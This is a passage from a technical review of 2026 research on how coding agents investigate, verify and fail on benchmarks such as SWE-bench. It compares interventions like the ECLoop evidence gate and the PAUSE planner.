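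Newer models also do more checking at higher effort settings. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found that Kimi K3 took more turns on SWE-bench Verified at higher effort, and that its reasoning increased most for verification. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found more verification at higher effort in all eight models they tested on SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at the highest setting tested, and the cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The extra work on these tasks was over-investigation, which the 2025 score would not have detected.

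The effect of more reasoning effort on success varied by model. Sun and colleagues used 44 Pro tasks and removed the repository history, where agents had been finding the original fixes. Between low effort and the highest setting tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 54.5% to 72.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 59.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 56.8% to 50.0%. Each model ran each task once per setting, so small differences could be chance. In a separate experiment on bugs that were already fixed, more reasoning effort made no clear difference.

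Reasoning is still useful. When Zeng and colleagues deleted all of Kimi K3's reasoning as the model worked, its success rate on Verified fell from 89.0% to 73.0%. When they deleted only repetition and padding, which made up 41% of the reasoning, the rate was 89.5%, so most of the deleted text had cost money without affecting the result.

The type of reasoning may matter more than its length. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, found that instructions to think deeply produced 2.2 times as much reasoning text, but typically no more hypotheses, evidence-gathering or verification, and no higher success rate. Of the features they annotated, only unsupported assumptions were associated with failure, and only weakly (correlation −0.19). These results fit the 2025 study's central idea better than they fit a simple warning against long reasoning.

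Sun and colleagues also tried a newer version of the cheap-run strategy, running each task at the lowest effort and repeating it at the highest only if the first attempt failed an external check. This resolves at least as many tasks as the high-effort runs alone, because a success on either attempt counts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, but costs rose for four of the eight models. The method also needs a reliable check of the answer, which the 2025 selection method did not need.

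Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues used the 0 to 10 score, so the regression and the selection result still cover only models from 2024 and early 2025.

### Looking for commitment inside the model

Judging finished runs can't reveal a problem while the agent is still working. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for an earlier signal in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for documents, and measured how similar the hidden states were across the ten runs at the fourth step. When the states were more similar, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35), which suggests that the agent had settled on an approach.

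Much of this signal came from the documents, since runs that had found similar text had similar hidden states. The association disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text, and it was also absent on hard questions. Hidden states were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong (0.932) as on those it got right (0.903), so the measure can't distinguish sound conclusions from confident mistakes.

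Mehta and Datta warn that settling on an approach is not itself a failure. It is premature only if the agent settles before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its course, and they did not observe this directly in their experiments. When they told the model to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but its answers were no more accurate. They have not tested the method on code.

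## How much investigation successful runs contain

If investigation helps, successful runs should contain more of it than failed ones, but early evidence seemed to show the opposite. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) cites 2025 work by Majgaonkar and colleagues, which found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent. Task difficulty could explain this link, as it could for the overthinking scores, because harder tasks produce both longer runs and more failures. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents should stop sooner.

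### Comparing runs on the same task

Mehtiyev and Assunção could control for difficulty because they had 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Nearly every agent had attempted every task once. The agents used eight scaffolds and 14 models, from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5.

For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful runs on other tasks, by 14.0% to 111.9%. The pattern reversed when different agents were compared on the same task. All the agents resolved 29 tasks and none resolved 55, which left 416 tasks with both successes and failures. When run lengths were averaged within each of these tasks, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, or 10% fewer. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

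Both results can hold in the same data, as an invented example with two agents and three tasks shows:

| Task | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Succeeds in 30 steps | Succeeds in 20 steps |
| Medium | Succeeds in 50 steps | Fails after 40 steps |
| Hard | Fails after 80 steps | Fails after 70 steps |

Both agents take more steps when they fail. The strong agent averages 40 steps in its successful runs and takes 80 in its failed one, while the weak agent takes 20 in its successful run and averages 55 in its failed ones. But on the medium task, the only one where one agent succeeds and the other fails, the successful run is longer.

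The example also shows why the reversal doesn't prove that longer runs help. The strong agent may succeed because it writes better code, and just happens to take more steps. Comparing runs within a task removes the effect of difficulty but leaves the differences between agents. To remove both, researchers would need several runs by the same agent on the same task, and here each agent had only one. (Cuadron and colleagues had repeated runs of o1, but their overthinking score doesn't measure investigation.)

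The number of steps in a run is a crude measure of how much the agent investigated. On one task, which needed a one-line fix to how the Django web framework rounds decimal numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36, both in the SWE-agent scaffold. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it over and over, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

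### What the better agents did

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the more of its first ten steps an agent spent editing, the lower its resolution rate tended to be (a correlation of −0.78 across 19 agents). Agents that made their first edit later did better, and so did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, though the correlation with validation was weaker (0.50).

These are correlations across 19 agents that differ in much more than their habits. Claude 3 Opus typically started editing at once and resolved 15.1% of the tasks, but it is also an older model that writes worse code, and forcing it to read first might not have helped much. One large exception was an agent built on the Doubao model, which spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and still resolved 78.5% of the tasks. The best agent resolved only slightly more, and it spent 39.3% of its steps on validation.

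Mehtiyev and Assunção also conclude that agents follow fixed strategies instead of adapting to the task. In the six agents they plotted, the timing of the first edit and the share of validation hardly changed with the length of the reference patch, the human fix stored with each task. But the length of a fix is a poor guide to how much an agent needs to investigate. Their data include 12 tasks that no agent resolved even though the fix changed at most ten lines in one file. All 19 agents also took more steps on tasks with lower resolution rates, so they adapted to difficulty in at least that way.

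### The model matters more than the scaffold

Some models appear in several scaffolds, which makes it possible to roughly separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Among the six models that ran in SWE-agent, the resolution rate varied by 51.5 percentage points, and among the six in OpenHands by 31.5. Switching between those two scaffolds changed the rate by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between OpenHands and another scaffold, Sonar, was 0.9 points.

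Mehtiyev and Assunção infer that the scaffold matters less as models improve. That trend is less clear than it appears, because those three numbers don't all come from comparing the same scaffolds. A third scaffold, from EPAM, resolved 76.8% of the tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent did with the same model. Scaffolds can also matter more on other kinds of work. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another.

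The amount of checking seems to depend mostly on the model. SWE-agent gives the model about 350 characters of instructions, while OpenHands gives it 5,602, including a workflow with separate phases for exploration and verification. Claude 4 Sonnet performed an average of 18.2 validation actions per run in SWE-agent and 20.0 in OpenHands.

### Agents that reach the right code and still fail

An agent can read a lot without reading the right things. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed TRAJEVAL in *Coherence Collapse* to measure this by comparing each run with the reference patch. They applied it to 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds.

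TRAJEVAL gives each stage of a run two scores. If *N* is the set of files that the reference patch changes and *V* is the set of files the agent viewed, then

precision = |*N* ∩ *V*| / |*V*| and recall = |*N* ∩ *V*| / |*N*|.

Precision is the share of the viewed files that the patch changes, and recall is the share of the changed files that the agent viewed. Suppose the patch changes two files, and the agent opens eight, including one of those two. Its precision is 1/8 and its recall is 1/2. If it then opens every file in the repository, its recall rises to 1 and its precision falls almost to zero. TRAJEVAL calculates the same two scores for the functions the agent read and for the functions it edited.

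Kim and colleagues then assigned each failed run to the first stage where its recall was below 0.5. If recall was at least 0.5 at every stage, they concluded that the agent had edited the right code but written a bad fix. The table gives the results for GPT-5 in SWE-agent. PolyBench Verified is a similar benchmark with 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Where the failed run fell short | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
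|---|---|---|
| Did not open the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened them but missed the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the right functions but edited others | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions but wrote a bad fix | 68.1% | 31.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models reached the last row in 60% to 69% of their failures, in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. More searching would probably not have saved most of those runs. On PolyBench, most failures came earlier, during searching or reading. One possible reason for the difference is that models have memorised parts of SWE-bench, which helps them find the relevant code.

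An agent needs to edit only half of the right functions to count in the last row. Kim and colleagues sorted 914 of these failures into finer categories. In 17.6%, the agent had edited the wrong function in the right file, and in 7.9% it had left the fix incomplete. In another 39.7%, it had reached the right code and then lost its own progress, usually by editing the same file repeatedly. In five runs, the agent wrote a patch identical to the reference and later overwrote it.

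Some agents understand the bug but fix it in the wrong place. In one of the 12 short tasks that no agent resolved, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting on certain screens. Saving the figure stores the doubled value, so each save and reload doubles it again. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but tried to prevent it by changing four files that handle the display. The reference patch adds three lines to the code that saves the figure. Mehtiyev and Assunção blame poor architectural judgement for ten of the 12 failures. Some of these tasks may also have unfair tests, given how many flaws OpenAI found in the tasks its model often failed.

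An agent can also find the right file without knowing that it has. Kim and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-5 that a file was relevant whenever it opened one that the reference patch changes. Its resolution rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%. This was an experiment, so it is good evidence that agents fail some tasks because they are unsure about what they have found. However, confirming files this way requires knowing the reference patch. When Kim and colleagues instead confirmed files that at least three of six other models had opened, the rate was 69.0%, and that smaller gain could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

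### Which reading was necessary

Kim and colleagues found that agents inspected 8 to 12 times as many files as the reference patch required, and 17 to 25 times as many functions. This doesn't necessarily mean they read too much, because a patch records only what its author changed, and a programmer usually has to read other code to decide what to change.

In the shop, the reference patch would change only the sales report. An agent that read the sales report, the billing program and the file containing `month_range` would have a precision of 1/3. An agent that read only the sales report would have a precision of 1, even though it didn't know how the rest of the shop used `month_range`. Reading the billing program lowers the first agent's precision, but that file showed why `month_range` should stay as it was.

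Kim and colleagues tried a broader standard that also counted the direct callers and callees of each changed function as necessary reading. The number of necessary files rose from about one to about 12, and average file recall fell from 0.756 to 0.292. Almost all failures then appeared to be search failures. The models kept the same ranking, but the finding that most agents reach the right code depends on the narrow standard. Kim and colleagues regard the narrow standard as a lower bound on what an agent needs to read and the broad one as an upper bound.

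In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used what successful agents had read to identify the code needed to resolve an issue. For each of 848 issues in 203 projects, they collected at least two successful runs and kept the lines that every run had viewed. A language model then added a few passages that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The necessary code spanned an average of 4.3 files per issue, while the patches changed 1.4. By this measure, agents had to read about two thirds of the necessary files but didn't have to change them.

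This standard is inexact too, since several agents can habitually open the same unhelpful file. It also doesn't cover issues that fewer than two of the runs resolved, which may need the most investigation.

### The cost of reading too little or too much

Zhang and colleagues used their standard to test how the code an agent reads affects its repairs. They had various search tools and agents pick five passages of code for each issue, then hid the rest of the repository from a separate repair agent running GPT-5.4. The repair agent resolved 4.7% of the issues with random passages, 48.0% with passages chosen by Claude Code, and 50.3% with passages chosen by Codex. With the reference passages, which contained all the code that successful runs had in common, it still resolved only 59.7%.

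The researchers also varied how much of the necessary code the repair agent could see, in steps from none to all, and sometimes added irrelevant code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports that, on the easier issues, most repairs failed when less than half of the necessary code was visible. The success rate jumped when the share rose from 50% to 75%. On the harder issues, extra context helped much less. Irrelevant code did little harm once the necessary code was visible.

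Because the researchers controlled what the repair agent saw, this is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of finished runs. It suggests that reading too little hurts the chance of success more than reading too much. The Decoder concludes that agents should filter less and read more, but the repair agent was given the irrelevant code, while an agent working alone would have to spend time and tokens finding and reading each extra file. The jump also means that one more file can help very little when the agent has seen a quarter of what it needs, but a great deal when it has seen half.

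On longer projects, agents that explored more also tended to do better. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) gave agents a series of connected tasks in seven repositories, where each agent had to build on its own earlier work. The score combined the new features an agent completed with the existing ones it left intact. Among models in the same scaffold, those that made more calls to read and search code generally scored higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each made more than 7,000 such calls and had the two highest scores among models run in their makers' own scaffolds.

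This correlation is based on three or four models per scaffold, and newer models may both explore more and write better code. The Gemini models fit the pattern badly. Deng and colleagues single out Gemini 3 Pro for reading too little, and it took the fewest turns. Yet it scored 24.3%, slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fully completed 13.4% of its tasks, the largest share of any agent in the study. Some of the exploration was also repetition, because Claude Code read more right after replacing its history with a summary.

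The best results came with a moderate number of test runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro tested a great deal and GPT 5.2-Codex hardly at all, and both scored lower. The worst results came from agents that repeatedly changed the same files without running tests in between.

### When failing runs go wrong

Zhao and colleagues studied when failing agents made their mistakes, which averages over whole runs don't show. They used 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by seven models in three scaffolds on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, and two people checked them against the full record.

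Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. At the median, the error that eventually caused the failure came at step 7, the point after which the agent never got back on course (called "lock-in" in the paper) came at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16.

An agent usually has fewer than five steps in which to recover, even though those medians are five steps apart. When Zhao and colleagues measured the gap within each run, the median was one step. There was no gap in 39.1% of the failed runs, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in is also judged in hindsight, so it shows that the agent did not recover afterward but not that recovery was impossible.

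In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not in a repository. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have revealed the mistake.

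Acting on an unchecked assumption caused 30.7% of the failures. Zhao and colleagues put another 3.7% in a separate category for acting before basic verification. Together, these premature commitments account for about a third of the failures. In another 14.9%, the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement, which more investigation would not necessarily have fixed. In 24.0%, it lacked knowledge of the subject or the tools.

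Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 28%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 24%, it kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of wasted steps. So an early mistake from too little investigation often led to a lot of useless investigation later.

Such runs are hard to catch while they are happening. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, without their outcomes, and had it judge whether each was already past lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it detected at most 28.8% of the runs that had locked in and flagged fewer than one in ten failures in advance.

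Among the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This comparison doesn't control for the task, so part of the difference may come from harder tasks, where an agent can see an error message and not know how to fix the problem.

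## Two checks placed before the first edit

Zhao and colleagues found that it is hard to tell during a run that an agent has gone wrong. A program doesn't have to spot the mistake if it steps in when the agent proposes an edit, which is easy to detect. Two systems from 2026 do this. ECLoop holds an edit until the agent has looked at particular pieces of code. PAUSE interrupts the first source-code edit regardless of what the agent has looked at, and gives the agent a repair plan.

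### How ECLoop turns a bug report into conditions

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ECLoop, a layer between the agent and the repository. ECLoop checks only edits and submissions, so the agent can freely read files, search and run diagnostic commands.

Before the agent starts, the language model that drives it reads the issue and an outline of the repository, then writes a list of conditions. Each condition describes something the agent should see before a certain kind of action. For example, the agent might have to view a function's callers (the other code that uses it) before editing the function, or look at the available tests before submitting. At this stage, a condition can refer to "the function to be edited" without naming one.

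ECLoop then ties the conditions to real code. It parses the source files to find functions and classes, and uses a call graph, a map of which functions call which, to find callers. A finished condition has four parts:

*φ* = ⟨*b*, *v*, *R*, sat⟩

Here *b* is the kind of action, *v* is the piece of code concerned, *R* is the event that must appear in the record of the run, and sat is 1 if that event has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. ECLoop drops any condition that it can't tie to something checkable, but the model may still leave out a useful check or ask for a pointless one. Some conditions stay abstract at first. For example, ECLoop can't look up the callers of "the function to be edited" until the agent proposes an edit.

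During the run, ECLoop converts each command and its output into events, such as viewing certain lines of a file or running a script that failed. Fixed rules compare these events with the conditions, so an agent can't satisfy a condition by claiming to have investigated. The paper's limitations section attributes this comparison to the model as well, which contradicts its description of the method. The agent sees a list of all unmet conditions throughout.

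When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, ECLoop selects the conditions that apply to that action. If *C* is the current set of conditions and *Z* the record so far, action *a* can proceed only if

{*φ* ∈ *C* : *φ* applies to *a* and sat(*Z*) = 0} = ∅.

Otherwise, ECLoop holds the action and tells the agent what is missing. It does this up to three times for the same target, then lets the action through and records which conditions remain unmet. Without this limit, one mistaken condition could block a run indefinitely.

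### An edit that waits for its callers

Suppose one condition in the shop example requires the agent to view a function's callers before editing it. The agent has read `month_range` and the sales report, and proposes to extend the range by a day. ECLoop looks up the callers of `month_range` and finds the sales report and the billing program. The record shows that the agent has viewed only the sales report, so ECLoop holds the edit and names the billing program as the unviewed caller.

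The agent opens the billing code, which changes sat from 0 to 1. If it notices that billing already adds a day, it can leave `month_range` alone and correct the report. If it overlooks the extra day and proposes the original edit again, ECLoop allows the edit, and customers get the wrong invoices. ECLoop would also allow the edit on the fourth attempt if the agent had never opened the billing code.

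The same condition can require unnecessary reading. An agent that correctly proposes to change the sales report might first have to read the page that displays the report and the program that emails it, although neither affects the fix. The condition can therefore delay an edit that isn't premature.

### ECLoop's results on SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with two models in two scaffolds. The two runs in each pair differed only in whether they used ECLoop.

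| Scaffold and model | Resolved without ECLoop | Resolved with ECLoop | Gain in percentage points | Tasks gained / lost | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 4.8 | 33 / 9 | −6.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 11.8 | 68 / 9 | −12.1% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 5.0 | 35 / 10 | −1.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 10.4 | 68 / 16 | −5.4% |

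The paper correctly describes these gains as percentage points. In relative terms, the rise from 56.2% to 68.0% means 21% more resolved tasks and 27% fewer failures.

Each version ran only once per task, so some of the difference could be luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and ECLoop's two smaller gains fall within that range. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because two runs picked at random usually differ by less than the best and worst of ten. All four comparisons also favoured ECLoop, each with a *p*-value below 0.001.

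Xu and colleagues attribute the lost tasks to the hold limit, which eventually let unsupported edits through. But without ECLoop, those edits would have gone through immediately, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the ordinary agent succeeded on these tasks. Normal variation between runs probably accounts for some of the losses.

Extra thinking about the patch didn't produce the same benefit. Xu and colleagues also tried Self-Refine, in which the model reviews and revises its finished patch up to three times. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 56.2% to 54.8% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 74.0%. These drops are small enough to be noise, but neither model showed any improvement.

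ECLoop also reduced token use in every set-up, even counting the call that wrote the conditions. With GPT-5-mini in mini-SWE-agent, the average fell from 179,000 tokens per task to 157,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent spent less time pursuing bad fixes. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found, that repairing the wrong problem wastes many steps. The token counts alone don't show where the savings came from, though.

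### Which parts of ECLoop made the difference

Xu and colleagues removed or replaced the parts one at a time to find out which mattered. They used GPT-5-mini in mini-SWE-agent on 100 randomly chosen tasks.

| Version | Tasks resolved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full ECLoop | 68 |
| Does not show the agent its unmet conditions | 63 |
| Does not update the evidence after each observation | 59 |
| Does not hold edits or submissions | 58 |
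| Uses a prose summary instead of structured conditions | 58 |

The version that didn't hold back any edits still showed the agent what evidence was missing, but it resolved ten fewer tasks than the full system. So the list of missing evidence seems to help less when the agent can ignore it.

A version that summarized the conditions in prose also resolved ten fewer tasks. This matters to anyone hoping to get the same benefit from advice in a prompt. But fixed rules can't check free prose, so the change may have weakened or disabled the gate as well as changing what the agent read. The version without holds had the same score, which fits that explanation. Structured conditions may help because a program can enforce them, and the agent may find prose just as easy to follow.

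These differences are uncertain because each version attempted the 100 tasks only once. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points on 500 tasks. With that much noise, the difference between two runs on 100 tasks would have a standard deviation of almost 5 points. The 5-point loss from hiding the conditions could easily be chance. The 10-point losses are stronger evidence, but the experiment can't reliably rank the parts.

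### Viewing code without understanding it

ECLoop can establish that an agent was shown a piece of code, but not that the agent understood it. *ContextBench* (2026) gives an idea of how much seeing and understanding can differ. Experts marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 issues, and the benchmark recorded what agents viewed as they worked. Before submitting, each agent also had to list the code it considered essential to its patch.

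Agents often left relevant code off the list even though they had already seen it. The benchmark's measure of this loss was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. ECLoop would count all of that code as seen. An omission doesn't prove that the agent misunderstood the code, though. An agent might read the billing code, draw the right conclusion and leave that code off the list because the patch doesn't change it.

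*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested files that give an agent background about a repository, and examined failed patches that nearly passed. In one, the task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent made the program retry after a failure. In another, the agent knew the rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. None of these failures came from a missing fact that such a file could have supplied.

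Kim and colleagues likewise found that in most of GPT-5's failed runs in SWE-agent on Verified, the agent edited the right functions but wrote a bad fix. An evidence gate might help with some of those failures, since an agent can find the right function without reading its callers, but the gate can't help when the agent has read everything relevant and still writes bad code.

### PAUSE supplies a plan at the first source-code edit

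*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the step from evidence to repair. The paper first examines 500 recorded runs by Qwen3-coder on Verified to see when the agent started changing the product. In 476 runs, the agent asked its editor to change a source file, not counting scratch files and scripts for reproducing the bug. The first such request came at a median of 60% of the way through the run's actions, and after the midpoint in 80.5% of these runs. Before that request, the agent mostly ran commands and read files.

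That median doesn't show that the agents investigated enough. The position depends on how much the agent does after the edit as well as before it, so an agent that first edits on step 6 and stops after step 10 has the same score as one that first edits on step 60 and stops after step 100. The measure also leaves out changes made through shell commands, so some agents changed the source earlier than it indicates. Despite editing late, Qwen3-coder resolved fewer than half of the Verified tasks in the same scaffold, OpenHands.

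PAUSE uses the first source-code edit as its trigger because a program can recognise it without asking a model. The procedure is:

1. The agent investigates as usual until it asks the editor to change a source file.
2. PAUSE blocks the request and sends the issue and the record so far to a "Planner", a separate call to a language model. The Planner doesn't see the proposed edit or the reasoning attached to it, and it can't open files or run commands.
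3. The Planner writes one plan, which gives the likely cause, the code to change and the repair it recommends.
4. PAUSE adds the plan to the agent's conversation, and the agent chooses what to do next. It can revise its edit, propose the same one again or investigate further.
5. PAUSE then switches itself off for the rest of the run.

In the shop, the agent might have read both `month_range` and the billing code before trying to edit the function. ECLoop would allow this edit because the agent has viewed both callers. A Planner reading the same record might notice that billing already adds a day and recommend changing the report instead. If the agent had never opened the billing code, the Planner could only guess that another caller existed.

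In practice, PAUSE misses some first edits. *Before the First Edit?* (Thupakula, 2026) audited the published runs and found a stored plan in 486 of 500 runs in OpenHands, 465 of 500 in SWE-agent and 260 of 500 in a scaffold called Pi. Of the 239 Pi runs that never triggered PAUSE, 136 ended with a change to an existing Python file. The agent had usually tried the editor first and got an error because it had formatted the request wrongly. In 90 of the runs, it then ran a shell command that appeared to write to the same file.

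In 19 SWE-agent runs on the pytest project, the agent successfully edited source files without triggering PAUSE. Thupakula suspects that the list of source folders omitted the one where pytest keeps its code. So PAUSE interrupts the first editor request for a file it recognises as source code, which isn't always the first change to the source.

ECLoop has a similar problem in mini-SWE-agent, where the agent works through shell commands. Thupakula tested a simple detector that looked for familiar write commands, using 30 shell actions chosen to be difficult. It recognised only 6 of the 21 that changed the source. ECLoop parses commands differently and may do better, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many edits it misses.

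### PAUSE's results on live runs

In the main live experiments, Qwen3-coder was the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was the Planner. The table's count of delivered plans comes from Thupakula's audit.

| Benchmark and scaffold | Plans delivered | Resolved without PAUSE | Resolved with PAUSE | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, OpenHands | 486 of 500 | 45.4% | 62.2% | 16.8 |
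| Verified, SWE-agent | 465 of 500 | 50.2% | 65.0% | 14.8 |
| Verified, Pi | 260 of 500 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| Multilingual, SWE-agent | 288 of 300 | 28.3% | 43.0% | 14.7 |

The improvements of "16.8%" and "14.7%" in the paper's abstract are percentage points. The relative increases in resolved tasks are 37% and 52%. Missing plans may be one reason for the smaller gain in Pi, though the scaffolds differ in other ways.

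Patel and colleagues compared PAUSE with two systems that intervene at other times. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first, LivePlan, which uses fixed rules to detect signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or a patch written before the agent has located the bug. When a rule detects a problem, LivePlan can get advice from a stronger model. In the second system, the SICA overseer, a model reviews the run at regular intervals.

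With GPT-5.6 Sol giving the advice in all three systems, SWE-agent resolved 65.0% of the Verified tasks with PAUSE, 61.8% with LivePlan and 67.6% with SICA. The advice cost about $26 each for PAUSE and LivePlan, and about $232 for SICA. PAUSE's result didn't differ significantly from LivePlan's (*p* = 0.11) or SICA's (*p* = 0.18), and the same was true on Multilingual. The abstract's conclusion that PAUSE is more effective than rule-based monitoring is therefore too strong, but there is better evidence that PAUSE costs much less than SICA.

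### Did the timing help, or the stronger model?

Three systems that used the same strong adviser at different times produced fairly similar results, which suggests that the adviser mattered a great deal. Patel and colleagues tested this more directly on recorded failures. They restored each run to the agent's last explicit reasoning step before its first source-code edit, then let it continue with different kinds of help. Of the failed Qwen3-coder runs, 223 had a suitable point to restore.

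| Help given to Qwen3-coder | Failed runs recovered out of 223 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 (4.0%) |
| A prompt to reconsider its reasoning | 13 (5.8%) |
| A plan from Qwen3-coder itself | 12 (5.4%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 (9.9%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (13.9%) |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) |

Every row has the same stopping point, history and remaining budget. When the agent's own model wrote the plan, the agent recovered only three more runs than it did with no plan. Most of the gain therefore came from the stronger model's advice. The pattern was similar for a second agent model, Devstral-small, which recovered 14 of its 174 eligible failures with no plan, 20 with its own plan and 53 with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol.

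LivePlan's results support the same conclusion. On the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, its rules combined with fixed messages raised DeepSeek-V3's resolution rate from 21.8% to 25.0%. With advice from the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex, the rate reached 34.1%. Liu and colleagues call a stronger adviser a prerequisite for useful intervention.

A weak adviser can do harm. When Patel and colleagues resumed the recorded runs on all 500 Verified tasks with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the number of resolved tasks fell from 228 to 217. Restarting the runs partway through caused some of this loss. Of the 178 runs that had originally succeeded, 10 failed when resumed without a plan, 10 failed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 failed with plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

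The comparison of 79 recoveries with 9 also makes the plan look more effective than it would against a simple retry. An agent that continues from the same history tends to repeat its mistake, especially at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. In the separate live experiment, the ordinary agent started afresh on the same 223 tasks and resolved 20.6% of them (about 46), many more than the 9 recovered by continuing without a plan. With PAUSE it resolved 40.4% (about 90), so the plan still helped.

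The experiments also didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol working alone as the agent, a comparison that would show how much of Sol's ability the cheaper agent could use. Sol may have memorised some of the original fixes. Patel and colleagues checked that the runs didn't expose the answers, but couldn't rule out exposure in training.

The timing test kept GPT-5.6 Sol as the Planner and varied the point of interruption across four points in each run. After each interruption, the run got the same number of further steps and a new plan based on the record up to that point. The table covers the 161 failed runs that could be restored and graded at all four points.

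| Point of interruption | Failed runs recovered out of 161 |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the actions | 43 (26.7%) |
| Last reasoning step before the first source-code edit | 56 (34.8%) |
| Immediately before that edit | 50 (31.1%) |
| After 90% of the actions | 50 (31.1%) |

Interrupting at the last reasoning step before the edit recovered the most runs, but its advantage over each of the other points was not statistically significant. Even the earliest interruption recovered about three quarters as many runs as the best one. The live version of PAUSE blocks the edit itself, so its timing is closest to the third row, which has the same result as an interruption near the end. The first source-code edit is a convenient place to intervene, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the best.

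By the 90% mark, the agent had usually edited the source, but the plan could still rescue the run. In another test, Patel and colleagues gave the GPT-5.6 Sol plans to fresh agents with clean repositories and full budgets. The fresh agents recovered 81 of the 223 tasks, compared with 79 when the agent kept its earlier work. Agents could often repair wrong edits in a private copy of the code, and keeping the old investigation mainly lowered cost. Neither test covers actions on a live system.

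### How often agents edit too soon

Neither system measures how often agents edit too soon. PAUSE stops correct first edits as well as incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues don't report how often ECLoop held an action. That number would count unmet conditions, some of which may have been irrelevant. ECLoop's gain in resolved tasks doesn't measure premature edits either, because ECLoop also checks submissions and guides the agent throughout the run.

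LivePlan gives a rough count of a more obvious error. It records a "plan violation" when an agent edits before locating the bug, finishes without a patch, or submits without validating its work. On the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, this happened in 80.7% of runs with DeepSeek-V3, 43.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.9% with MiniMax-M2.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, the figures were 28.2%, 7.7% and 6.2%. Since the category includes skipped validation, early edits alone may be much less common.

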